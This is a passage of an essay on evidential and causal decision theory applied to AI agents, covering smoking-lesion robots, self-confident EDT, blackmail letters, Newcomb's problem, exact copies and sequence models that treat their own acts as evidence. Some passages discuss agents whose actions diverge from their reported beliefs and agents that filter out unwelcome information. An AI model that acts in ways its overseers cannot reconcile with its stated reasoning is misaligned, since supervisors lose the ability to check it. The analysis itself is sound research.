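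Demski suggested another rule, which compares each act with its alternative using the beliefs that the act itself would support. He noted that it is close to Jeffrey's ratifiability. If a robot smokes, it is probably a smoke-lover and will be destroyed anyway, so smoking gains it 10. If it abstains, the same comparison gives a loss of 10, so the smoke-lover smokes. But Treutlein pointed out that the rule fails in the second case. A smoke-lover that abstains has at most an even chance of being on the list. Under the beliefs that abstaining supports, abstaining is therefore at least 40 better than smoking, while under the beliefs that smoking supports, smoking is only 10 better than abstaining. The robot therefore abstains, and Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than it had seemed to.

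The decision module already treats the robot's actual utilities as certain when it values outcomes. The remaining option is for it to do the same when it assigns probabilities, as in Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident decision theory.

### Luminosity and the bet that Jane must lose

A condition is *luminous* if an agent can know that it holds whenever it holds. The term comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that no interesting condition is luminous. Isaacs and Levinstein apply this to an agent's decision situation, which consists of its credences, its utilities and its available acts. No one can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People are often surprised by their own utilities, as when they find themselves eating another biscuit though they thought they would rather lose weight. An agent can also be uncertain about which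 acts are available. In one example, John bends down for a $100 bill, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital, so picking up the bill was never an act available to him.

Ordinary decision theories still give a verdict for an agent that cannot observe its own goals, because they require the agent to have credences and utilities but don't require it to know what they are. Isaacs and Levinstein think the verdict is sometimes wrong. In their example, Jane's credence that it will rain is one half, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is *not* one half and costs her $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she takes it and loses $1.

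Nobody with Jane's credences could have won the bet she took. Losing a bet on the rain at the same odds would have been bad luck, since someone with exactly her credences might have won it. Isaacs and Levinstein rule out choices like Jane's with a principle they call *Anti-Futility*, under which a rational agent will not choose A over B if, given the facts of its decision situation, A must turn out worse. Maximising expected utility in the ordinary way violates this principle.

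An agent like Jane can lose even more systematically. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each equally likely, whatever the weather. Someone offers her two tickets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low. The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. When her credence is high, she values the first ticket at 30 cents and the second at 20, so she buys only the first and loses 25 cents, because that ticket pays only when her credence is low. When her credence is low, the two values are swapped, so she buys only the second and again loses 25 cents, because that ticket pays only when her credence is high.

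Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even people who are grossly ignorant of what they believe need not be open to sure losses, provided that their beliefs about the world and their beliefs about those beliefs fit together in the right way. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly restrict their own result, since their ticket seller needs a buyer who doesn't trust her own credences, such as Jane. When Jane's credence in rain is low, she thinks rain is only 40% likely even supposing that her credence is high.

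### Self-confident EDT

Let D be the proposition that the agent's credences, utilities and available acts are what they actually are. Self-confident EDT adds D to the condition in the ordinary formula:

V*(A) = P(K | A and D) × u(A, K) + P(not-K | A and D) × u(A, not-K)

The agent doesn't have to believe D or be able to say what it is. The rule uses whichever version of D is true, much as an ordinary decision rule uses an agent's actual utilities whether or not the agent could list them. Jane would refuse the bet on her credence because the probability of her winning given her actual credence is zero.

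Isaacs and Levinstein would build a robot servant, Hal, on this rule, so that it gets the benefits of self-knowledge without having it. They also appeal to a theorem by I. J. Good, which applies when acts neither affect the states nor carry evidence about them. Under those conditions, an agent should expect to choose at least as well with credences that take account of a further truth as with its present ones. The theorem doesn't cover the cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that credences conditional on a truth are more accurate, and that a theory that recommends acting on less accurate ones is to that extent irrational. An EDT agent need not accept this, so the argument is more likely to persuade the agent's builder than the agent.

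The formula also shows why Susan, the smoker who doesn't know which brand she prefers, can accept the Camel. Her preference has a probability of either 0 or 1 given D, and nothing can be evidence for or against a proposition whose probability is 0 or 1.

Demski's robots are a similar case. A smoke-lover's chance of being destroyed, given its actual utility function, is 1 whether or not it smokes. Smoking is worth -90 and abstaining -100, so it smokes. For the other type, the chance is 0 and smoking is worth -1, so it abstains. The rule also gives the best result in Treutlein's case, where the smoke-lover is certain to be destroyed and so can enjoy smoking without becoming ill later.

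| Rule | Smoke-lover in Demski's case | Smoke-lover in Treutlein's case |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | abstains, with rare exceptions | smokes, if smokers are nearly all smoke-lovers |
| CDT | smokes | abstains |
| Averaging over both types' utilities | smokes, as does the other type | abstains |
| Demski's comparison rule | smokes | abstains |
| Self-confident EDT | smokes | smokes |
| Self-confident CDT | smokes | smokes |

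The last two rows agree because the utility function was the only hidden link between smoking and the hunter. Once the rule takes the utility function as given, smoking provides no further evidence about the hunter, so EDT no longer relies on a spurious correlation and CDT leaves out no useful information.

This would be easy to build into the robots. When the decision module requests the probability of destruction if the robot smokes, it would have to specify a robot *with this utility function*. The epistemic module can compute that probability, since it has information about which robots the hunter targets. But a designer who can connect the modules in this way could probably also just give the epistemic module the utility function.

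EDT robots would not reliably make the change themselves, so someone would have to make it for them. In the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a reader suggested that the robots might hand over to CDT successors that could consult their true utility function. Another commenter replied that robots that do not love smoking would see a risk in this, because for all they know, they are smoke-lovers and their successors would waste money on cigarettes. Handing over would therefore be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and EDT smoke-lovers would avoid it for the same reason they avoid smoking. Switching to self-confident EDT would be equally strong evidence of this.

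### Influences that the rule does not cover

An act can still be evidence about something that D leaves out. Suppose that all robots like smoking and the hunter instead destroys those from a faulty production batch, which makes up half the population. All robots explore by smoking 1% of the time, and the fault makes robots from the batch light up another 1% of the time without having chosen to. If they otherwise abstain, two thirds of smokers come from the faulty batch. Smoking is then worth 10 - 67 = -57 and abstaining about -50. Every robot has the same utility function, so adding D to the condition changes nothing, and self-confident EDT tells them all to abstain. (If they had started out smoking, the fault would hardly affect how often they smoked, and they would carry on.)

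One could extend the rule to cover the batch. Isaacs and Levinstein consider a similar objection, that if agents should be self-confident, they might as well be "height-confident" and act as if they were sure of their actual height. They reply that ordinary decision theory has no access to an agent's height, but that making an agent height-confident might be a good idea if someone could build one whose choices were sensitive to its height. So the rule can let an agent take for granted any fact that its decision process can use. A robot could act as if it were sure of its batch if its decision module could read a batch number, but not if the fault had left no trace that the module could detect.

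It also matters whether D includes the agent's decision rule. In an informal passage, Isaacs and Levinstein say that a self-confident agent should bet at any odds on its actual decision rule. Their formal definition leaves the rule out, so an act may still be evidence about which rule the robot follows.

### Systems without a separate utility function

Demski's robots and Hal have a utility function that the decision rule can refer to. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is a good model of at least some artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can, the program may store its expected reward as an explicit number. A system trained another way may have nothing inside it labelled as its goals.

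*Constructivists* about credences and utilities think this is true of people as well, because they take credences and utilities to be a way of summarising an agent's preferences. This creates a difficulty for self-confidence. The usual methods count an agent as certain of anything it will bet on at any odds, so an agent that bets this way on its own credences can't also be unsure what they are. Isaacs and Levinstein respond with a theorem that starts from two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and another of what it finds more likely. The second ranking can represent doubts about the agent's own credences that never show up in its bets. But applying this to a machine would require a way of measuring its confidence that didn't rely only on its choices.

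*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tries to infer language models' beliefs from their decisions, runs into a related problem. An agent whose preferences vary with some sign of the state of the world can behave exactly like an agent that takes the sign as evidence about the state. The paper adopts the convention of counting whatever helps to predict the state as belief. That is reasonable for measuring beliefs, but applying self-confident EDT requires knowing what belongs in the utility function. If a model turns down cigarettes whenever the packet is red, it may dislike red packets or think they are more dangerous. Both descriptions fit its choices, but they put different utilities into D and may therefore give different probabilities of harm.

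A system's inability to observe its own goals may not matter if the aim is only that it doesn't accept losses in exchange for good news. It would be safe if its choices matched those of a self-confident agent under some reasonable description. But the rule can't serve as a design for such a system, because the system has no separate component for its goals that a developer could connect to the calculation. The developer would have to train the system to behave this way and test the result, or rely on what it can report about its preferences. Experiments would be needed to find out what it can report.

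Another approach is to have the agent's beliefs cover the agent itself. AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of a general agent, predicts its observations by considering every computable environment, but it does not predict its own acts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI does not draw its acts from its belief distribution, and that they are harder to compute than any environment it considers. The paper studies versions of AIXI in which the same rules must explain both acts and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives its agents a self-model that predicts their next act from their history. When planning, an agent replaces this self-model with the policy it is evaluating, but it still treats each act as evidence about the world.

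An agent of this kind can learn about its tendencies by observing its past acts, and with a long enough history its next act might add very little to what it knows. This learning could be slow for Demski's robots. If they faced the hunter's problem repeatedly at the rates calculated above, a smoke-lover would smoke about 15 times in 1,000 and a robot of the other type about 10 times. EDT gives the smoke-lover a reason to behave almost like the other type, so its record is weak evidence of what it wants.

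### Acting without being able to say why

The philosopher Frank Jackson held that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. Self-confident EDT may not meet this requirement, since the agent that bets its life for a nickel could not explain why it accepted the bet.

Isaacs and Levinstein reply that other decision theories fail Jackson's test too. Under the ordinary theory, someone who thinks rain is very likely should accept an even bet on it, even if they have no idea how likely they think it is. But that person can't tell that the theory recommends the bet. The two argue that any agent unsure of its decision situation is partly sleepwalking, so it might as well take winning bets.

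That is a good answer if the only question is which choices turn out best for the agent. But people who supervise an AI also want to understand its choices, and a gap between what it believes and what it does is a problem for them. In Treutlein's case, a self-confident smoke-lover would report an even chance of being on the list, calculate from this that smoking is worth -40, and then smoke. Someone who checked its reasoning against its beliefs would probably suspect a malfunction or hidden information. There is hidden information, in the utility function that the robot cannot see.

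## Predictors, blackmail and copies

Self-confident EDT removes correlations that run through an agent's goals, because it treats those goals as settled. But an act can also be correlated with something in the world because someone has studied how the agent makes decisions, or because another agent decides the same way. In the blackmail case that Fallenstein found more convincing than the smoking problem, the correlation exists because a researcher has read the agent's source code.

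### The researcher's letter

An AI agent that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code, can predict how it would respond to a letter, and knows whether there is a scandal. The researcher writes to the agent in only two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the letter, the researcher explains this rule and asks for a sum c, but doesn't reveal which situation the agent is in. Soares and Fallenstein set c at $100 million and assume that the researcher's predictions are always right.

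An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses c, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays whenever c is below $150 million, even though paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

To see what this costs, take 1,000 such agents, half of which would pay on receiving the letter and half of which would refuse.

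| | 500 payers | 500 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals | 2 | 2 |
| Letters received | 498 | 2 |
| Payments made | 498 | 0 |
| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

Scandals are equally common among payers and refusers. A payer's expected loss is 0.996c + 0.004 × $150 million, and a refuser's is 0.004 × $150 million, so a policy of paying costs 0.996c on average. An EDT agent that could choose its policy before any letter arrived would choose to refuse, because its policy becomes evidence about the scandal only once a letter arrives.

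An EDT agent pays $100 million only if the researcher's predictions are right at least about 99.8% of the time. At 99% accuracy it pays at most about $43 million, and at 90% at most about $5 million. The accuracy has to be this high because scandals are rare, so a letter to an agent that refuses to pay may well be the result of a wrong prediction.

### Knowing that one is a payer

Soares and Fallenstein present this as a case that Eells's defence does not cover. Carlsmith agrees, arguing that the agent will still pay however much introspective access we imagine it has. Whether this is right depends on what the researcher looks at.

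Suppose the researcher bases the forecast on a standing disposition in the agent's code, and the agent knows what that disposition is. If the agent knows it is a payer, it can infer from the letter that there is no scandal. That remains true if it refuses this once, because the forecast came from the disposition. Paying would cost c and give no further evidence against a scandal, so the agent refuses. If the agent knows it is a refuser, it can infer from the letter that there is a scandal. Paying would not change this, so it refuses in this case too.

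The agent refuses either way, so it was never a payer. An EDT agent can therefore have stable self-knowledge that it is a refuser, but not that it is a payer. Self-knowledge saves the agent 0.996c on average, and in return it only has to accept that any letter it receives means there is a scandal. Refusing is also the only ratifiable act, since an agent that supposes it has decided to pay will conclude that there is no scandal and that it could keep its money.

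Knowing its own disposition undermines an EDT agent's reason to pay only if the agent still gives some probability to acting against that disposition. If it is completely certain that it will pay, refusing has no evidential value, so it pays. *Functional Decision Theory* credits Spohn with observing that extreme enough starting beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything.

A commenter on Fallenstein's original post considered nearly the same defence and rejected it. In the defence, the agent knows that it is the type that pays, so even when it imagines refusing, it still thinks the researcher expected it to pay. The commenter thought an agent that imagines refusing would more likely conclude that this line of argument had failed, and that the researcher had foreseen the refusal and written because of a scandal. The commenter added that an agent following the chicken rule couldn't predict its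 own payment, so it would pay.

The disagreement is about which belief an agent should give up when it imagines doing something unexpected. It could treat the refusal as a lapse the researcher didn't foresee, or conclude that it was wrong about itself. If the researcher never mispredicts an act, only the second is possible. EDT doesn't determine which belief to give up, because that depends on how the agent thinks the researcher makes predictions.

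In an intermediate case, the researcher foresees the act itself with probability f and otherwise relies on the agent's disposition. The agent knows its disposition but thinks it could still act against it.

| Chance that the researcher foresees the act (f) | Most that a known refuser would pay | Most that a known payer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.001 | $30 million | $600 |
| 0.01 | $107 million | $6,000 |
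| 0.5 | $149 million | $600,000 |
| 0.99 | $150 million | $43 million |
| 1 | $150 million | $150 million |

The two columns differ because the letter supports opposite conclusions for the two agents. A known refuser who gets the letter is almost sure that there is a scandal, so it will pay a lot for even weak evidence that there isn't. A known payer is almost sure that there is no scandal, and refusing barely lowers its confidence unless the researcher is nearly infallible.

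At a price of $100 million, a known refuser would pay if f is above 0.8%, and a known payer would refuse unless f is above 99.8%. Between those values, the agent can't stably believe that it is either one. If it knows its own policy, it has to settle on paying some of the time. If a researcher who can't foresee the act predicts payment as often as the policy produces it, the agent settles on paying with a probability of about 0.4% when f is 0.5, and about 20% when f is 0.99. It pays in response to a larger share of the letters that arrive, about a quarter when f is 0.5 and 98% when f is 0.99, because a researcher who foresees payment nearly always writes. But even when f is 0.99, the researcher usually foresees a refusal and doesn't write, so the agent pays only about $20 million on average, compared with $99.6 million for an agent that always pays. Self-knowledge therefore helps a good deal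 here unless the researcher can see almost everything about the coming act that the agent can't.

### The same reasoning in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent knows that it is disposed to take one box, and that the predictor filled the boxes on the basis of this disposition. The million is then in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Its belief that it is a one-boxer is therefore as unstable as the belief that it is a payer. If it knows instead that it is disposed to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and it still gets $1,000 more by taking both.

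In the blackmail case, this reasoning saves the agent a lot of money. In Newcomb's problem, it leads the agent to take both boxes, so an accurate predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Eells was content with this result. Carlsmith is interested in EDT largely because it recommends one-boxing and cooperating with copies, and he thinks the theory would lose much of its appeal if it stopped doing so.

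Carlsmith also describes a more aggressive blackmailer, who predicts each year whether a homeowner will pay her $1,000. She puts termites in the house only if she predicts that the homeowner won't pay, but she writes to the homeowner either way. An EDT agent pays and stays free of termites. But an agent that knows it is a payer can tell that its house is safe, so it keeps the $1,000. An agent that reasons this way is not a payer, so it gets termites every year. The self-knowledge that protects an agent from a predictor who only reports a harm therefore exposes it to one who causes the harm in response to her prediction.

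In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has a computer virus that will crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying really does prevent the crash, so there is no spurious correlation, and CDT and EDT agents both pay, however well they know themselves. An agent that would certainly refuse would never face the threat. An agent can therefore be safe in the narrow sense that it never pays merely for good news, and still be an easy target for blackmail.

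### Playing against an exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents that each know the other is identical. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent that thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An EDT agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

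The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability m, the evidential value of cooperating is 2m and that of defecting is 3 - 2m, so an EDT agent cooperates if m is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI might be in this position with its own programmers, if they know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time.

Now suppose the agent knows that its program leads it to cooperate. The copy runs the same program, so it will cooperate too. Given that, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, and they get 1 each.

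This reasoning is sound if each agent can depart from the program independently, for example by occasionally acting on its own random draw. Once the program is known, one agent's act then gives no further evidence about the other's. But two deterministic agents with identical inputs can't depart from it independently. Carlsmith imagines that you and your copy have whiteboards far apart, and that whatever you write on yours, even on a whim, will appear on the other. If you suppose that you defect, you must suppose that your copy does too, so the outcome that made defecting look attractive, in which only you defect, can't occur. Knowing its program makes an agent defect against an exact copy only if it treats its unexpected act as a lapse that the copy doesn't share.

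*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains why copies and predictors differ. Two copies act alike because they use similar decision functions, the rules that turn an agent's situation into a choice. A predictor may decide completely differently, but takes the agent's decision function as an input. The agent may be able to find out in advance what the predictor examined, which it needs to know to screen off the prediction. But it can't screen off a copy's act without the result of a calculation it is still carrying out.

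The table compares what an EDT agent does in these cases with the policy that would serve it best if it could choose one before anyone predicted or copied it.

| Problem | EDT, disposition unknown | EDT, disposition known | Best policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal letter | pays | refuses | refuse |
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both | take one box |
| Termites | pays | refuses | pay |
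| Virus | pays | pays | refuse |
| Exact copy | cooperates | defects, if it treats an unexpected act as its own lapse | cooperate |

The middle column assumes that predictors base their predictions only on the agent's disposition. An agent that knows its disposition reaches the best policy only in the first case.

### Which correlations count?

An evidentialist who wants to ignore the smoking gene but cooperate with a copy needs a reason to treat the two correlations differently. The post *How to not do decision theory backwards* observes that cooperating because the copy is guaranteed to do the same also sounds like managing the news. Functional decision theory's reason is that the agent is its algorithm, so it controls every copy. The same post objects that many people seem to adopt this picture of themselves only because it supports cooperation. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that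 nobody has a formal method for determining which facts depend on an algorithm's output, and calls this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

Ramsey wrote that, from the agent's point of view, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, takes this to mean that agents treat their free acts as independent of everything except the effects of those acts. If so, a smoker who takes smoking as a sign of the gene has made a mistake about probability, which is not a flaw in EDT.

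Price uses this to defend taking one box, although it seems to support taking both. He proposes that an outcome counts as an effect of an act if the act is still evidence for the outcome to a well-informed agent who is deliberating. If the agent's choice is still evidence for what is in the box in this way, then the choice causes what is in the box, in Price's sense, and both EDT and CDT recommend one-boxing.

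Price tests whether a correlation is genuine by imagining that a coin toss assigns people to one act or the other. People assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as anyone else, so the correlation between smoking and the gene is spurious. The correlation in Newcomb's problem is genuine if people assigned to take one box would still find the million, which would require a predictor who could foresee the toss. Price accepts that a more realistic predictor could not do this, and that Newcomb's problem would then belong with the smoking case.

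The test's implication for the scandal letter is less clear. If the researcher can't foresee the coin flip, the correlation disappears and the agent should refuse. If the researcher can foresee it, the outcomes match the table of 1,000 agents. Among all the agents, those whose coin lands on paying lose far more than those whose coin lands on refusing. Among the agents that receive letters, payers lose $100 million each and refusers lose $150 million each. An agent that has received the letter belongs in the second comparison, so under the test it seems that it should pay.

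Price has another argument that may avoid this result. While an agent deliberates, it can't regard its act as correlated with anything it could find out beforehand, because it could then choose to break the correlation. If the trading agent could phone someone who knew about the scandal and learned that there was none, it would refuse to pay and prove the researcher wrong. On this argument, the correlation counts only if the agent can't find out about the scandal in time, which is less plausible for a rumour about a chief executive than for the contents of a sealed box.

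A causal theorist will say that Price has changed the meaning of "cause". Price replies with an analogy to chance. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays $100 for heads or $50 for tails, and a reliable crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails 99% of the times you bet on it. Betting on heads is then worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis held that someone with this kind of evidence should follow it and set the known chances aside. Price asks why Lewis would not also set causal beliefs aside in Newcomb's problem. He acknowledges one difference between the cases. Two-boxers tell one-boxers that they could have had another $1,000, whereas nobody can tell someone who bet on tails and won that heads would have paid more. Price denies that the one-boxers could have had the extra money, because in his sense of "cause" a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have found the opaque box empty.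 Two-boxers are unlikely to accept that, since it assumes the account of causation that they reject.

Carlsmith relies on practice rounds. If you could play Newcomb's problem with toy money as often as you liked, you would find that the box was full whenever you took it alone, and you would start to feel that you controlled what was in it. If you practised with the blackmailer's letters, you would find that deciding to refuse made the letters rarer but left scandals as common as before. This separates the cases in the way most people want, but it does so by comparing policies over many rounds, which an EDT agent holding a single letter doesn't do.

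The agent could therefore follow the policy it would have committed to before it learned anything. It would refuse to pay the researcher, take one box and cooperate with its copy. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this approach but notes two problems. The agent must sometimes give up money even when it is certain to gain nothing by doing so, and it isn't clear how much knowledge the agent should set aside when it chooses the policy.

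In an online discussion, someone asked whether EDT makes any mistakes once the agent accounts for everything it knows about its own thinking. The questioner had tried to find an abstract fact that affects both a choice and something unrelated to it. The best attempt was a law of physics that influences both how much gum agents chew and how many planets there are. This example failed because the law could affect chewing only through the impulses that evolution produced, and an agent that knew its own impulses would already have accounted for them.

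The questioner saw one possible exception: an agent that reaches a conclusion by evidential reasoning but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse. Its impulses could be correlated with almost anything, so the questioner suggested that it think of itself as choosing its conclusion rather than its final act. This would prevent van Fraassen's prisoners from treating silence as a sign that both had slipped, and it would preserve cooperation with a copy, which reaches the same conclusion. But a researcher who has read the source code can predict a conclusion as well as an act, so the suggestion wouldn't stop an agent from paying when it gets the letter.

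### Paying not to know

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". An agent that values good news may pay to avoid bad news. Another commenter on Fallenstein's post pointed out that if the trading agent heard about the researcher's plan, it would block the researcher's calls and send the letters to its spam folder. With c at $100 million, such a filter would be worth up to $99.6 million to an agent that expected to pay. An agent that knew it would refuse to pay would not need the filter, so self-knowledge removes this reason for avoiding information.

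CDT agents can have a similar reason to restrict themselves. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a CDT agent would pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box. Self-knowledge doesn't remove this reason. The agent wants the potion because it knows that it would otherwise take both boxes.

In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would also pay not to learn what is in the opaque box, because it would take both boxes if it knew. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case with a $1 fee. They don't think this is EDT's worst failing, since the payment at least keeps the agent from later making a choice that it now regards as a mistake. If the agent knows the disposition that the predictor examined, it will take both boxes whether or not it learns what is in the opaque box, so it has no reason to pay.

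The prisoner John, who can pay $1 to make any later light red, has no later choice to protect. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate his probabilities for a version with one bright light and one dim one, so that he never has the same experience twice. Counting prisoners gives the same probabilities. Suppose 200 prisoners always pay when they see red, 200 others never do, and the coin lands heads for half of each group.

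| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by prisoners whose coin landed heads | 29 | 20 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners whose coin landed tails | 189 | 180 |
| Chance of torture on seeing red | 0.867 | 0.9 |
| Prisoners tortured | 100 | 100 |

Paying adds nine red lights to each of the first two rows, so a red light becomes slightly less alarming, but just as many prisoners are tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to send you false warnings along with the real ones, so that each warning worries you less. An EDT agent would not buy the false warnings in advance, but it would be glad to learn that it had already bought them. John pays now because paying is evidence that he has paid before.

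Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence obviously can't help John, because the correlation depends on what he chooses and not on any feeling he has beforehand. They have a point, but John lacks one piece of self-knowledge. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, but he doesn't know which way. Suppose he learned that he was a payer. His chance of torture would be 0.867, and breaking his habit just this once, if he could, would save him a dollar without changing that chance. He would therefore refuse, and as with the scandal letter, the only stable belief would be "I am a refuser".

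Isaacs and Levinstein exclude this by making John certain that he never varies. The John of the other round is then an exact copy of him, and in another version they replace that copy with a twin. They add that the argument still works if John is a little less certain. Self-knowledge therefore protects John only if he treats his present choice as independent of his other one, which is the assumption that makes an agent defect against its copy. Evidentialists who want to cooperate with copies will find it hard to explain why John shouldn't pay. They could say that cooperating is a good policy and paying is a bad one, but then they are comparing policies instead of applying EDT to a single act. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring a ratifiable act would probably also keep John from paying, but they reject the requirement because it forbids every option in some problems.

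Wells objects in *Evidence and Rationalization* that EDT lets an agent choose in advance which act will count as rational under the theory. In Wells's example, Sue can take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. Before choosing, she may look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A reliable predictor set up the boxes and switches, choosing among four equally likely arrangements for each prediction.

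| Prediction | Both switches on | One switch on | One switch on | Both switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue takes A | money in A | green on, money in A | green on, money in B | money in B |
| Sue takes B | money in B | red on, money in B | red on, money in A | money in A |

Suppose Sue looks at the red switch and it is on. If she takes A, the predictor expected A, and the only arrangement with that prediction and red on has the money in A, so A is worth $100. If she takes B, the money is there in two of the three possible arrangements, so B is worth about $67. If the red switch is off, A is worth about $33 and B is worth nothing. Sue therefore takes A whatever she sees. If she looks at the green switch instead, the same reasoning makes her take B whatever she sees. Before she looks, all her options are worth $50, so EDT allows her to look at either switch. Wells calls this "an irrational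 policy of managing its own requirements". Two duplicates of Sue who shared their winnings but looked at different switches would foreseeably disagree about which box to take.

Self-knowledge is part of the problem here, because Sue can foresee the effect of looking only if she knows how she will reason afterwards. It would help her more to know which choice the predictor expected. If she knew that the predictor expected A, she would take A when the red switch was on and B when it was off, and she would win 75% of the time. But the switch would be off three times in four, so she would usually take B, and a reliable predictor would not have expected A. So she can't stably know that she is someone who takes A, or that she is someone who takes B. She could, however, know that she is equally likely to take either. If the predictor knew no more than that, the boxes would look equally good to her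 whichever switch she saw, and looking would not commit her to either.

Sue's behaviour is odd, but it isn't unsafe in the narrow sense. She loses nothing by looking, since each box has an even chance of containing the money. But someone who controlled which switch she could see would also control which box she took.

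## Where evidential reasoning appears in learning systems

Every agent discussed so far was given a decision rule. Developers don't write such a rule into a language model, so whatever rule it follows has to come from its training. Much of that training teaches it to predict recorded behaviour, which yields the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

### What a system can learn by watching

Suppose a system studies health records from the population in the original smoking example. It finds that 73% of smokers and 17% of abstainers came to harm, which is all an EDT agent needs. The records also contain the overall rate of 45%, which a CDT agent would use for both acts, but they don't indicate that this is the right figure, because they would look the same if smoking caused the harm.

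Researchers could tell the difference with an experiment. If they tossed a coin to decide who smoked, 45% of each group would come to harm. MacDermott and colleagues point out that data for EDT is therefore easier to collect. Researchers only need to watch similar agents face the same choice and record what they did and how they fared. CDT requires someone to assign the acts at random, and in a problem like Newcomb's the predictor must not foresee the assignment.

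Medical records have the same weakness. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives an example in which doctors prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered anyway. The records make the drug look more effective than a randomised trial would.

A system learns nothing false from such records. If it sees a stranger smoking, 73% is the right estimate of the stranger's risk. A problem arises when the system uses the same figure for its own act.

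### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works through a small example of this with a sequence model, a program that predicts each item in a series from the items before it. Language models are sequence models whose items are pieces of text.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

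The model works well as a predictor. When it sees the expert open box 1, it predicts a prize and is right. Now suppose it has to open a box itself, by imitating the expert. It picks each box with probability one half, because that is how often the expert did. Say it picks box 1. If it treats this like any other item in the series, Bayes' theorem gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

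The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2, even though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

They fix this by treating the model's own acts as interventions, as a CDT agent does. The calculation then leaves out how likely the expert would have been to open box 1, so the chance that the prize is there stays at one half. What the model finds still counts as evidence, so if it opens box 1 and sees a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

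The delusion does no harm when the model makes a single choice, but it does when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best. If it treats its own pulls as evidence of which arm is best, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies those odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3.

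| How the model treats its own pull | Change in the odds after a win | Change in the odds after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| as evidence | × 18 | × 2 |
| as an intervention | × 3 | ÷ 3 |

A deluded model therefore becomes more confident in an arm even when pulling it doesn't win. In one of three sample runs, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. In another it settled mostly on a different bad arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up on the best arm in all three runs, pulling it in at least four of the last five turns each time.

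This is the same mistake about probability that an EDT smoker makes, but it isn't yet news management, because the model doesn't choose a box in order to get good news. It would come closer if someone pursued a goal by specifying a good outcome and asking the model which act usually precedes it. Ortega and colleagues warn against this method too. In the smoking population, abstaining protects nobody, but 27% of smokers and 83% of abstainers escape harm, so about 75% of those who escape are abstainers. A model that has to fill in the act in a record ending in "no harm" will therefore abstain about three times in four, which amounts to managing the news without an explicit decision rule.

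### Knowing who acted

In the recordings, the expert's choice correlates with the prize's location because the expert knew where the prize was. The model didn't have this information, so its own choice is unrelated to the location. If the model takes into account that it picked box 1 itself, and did so at random, ordinary conditioning gives the right answer of one half. An EDT agent with this knowledge doesn't need to treat interventions specially. This is an easier version of the tickle defence, because the agent only has to know which acts were its own and what information went into them.

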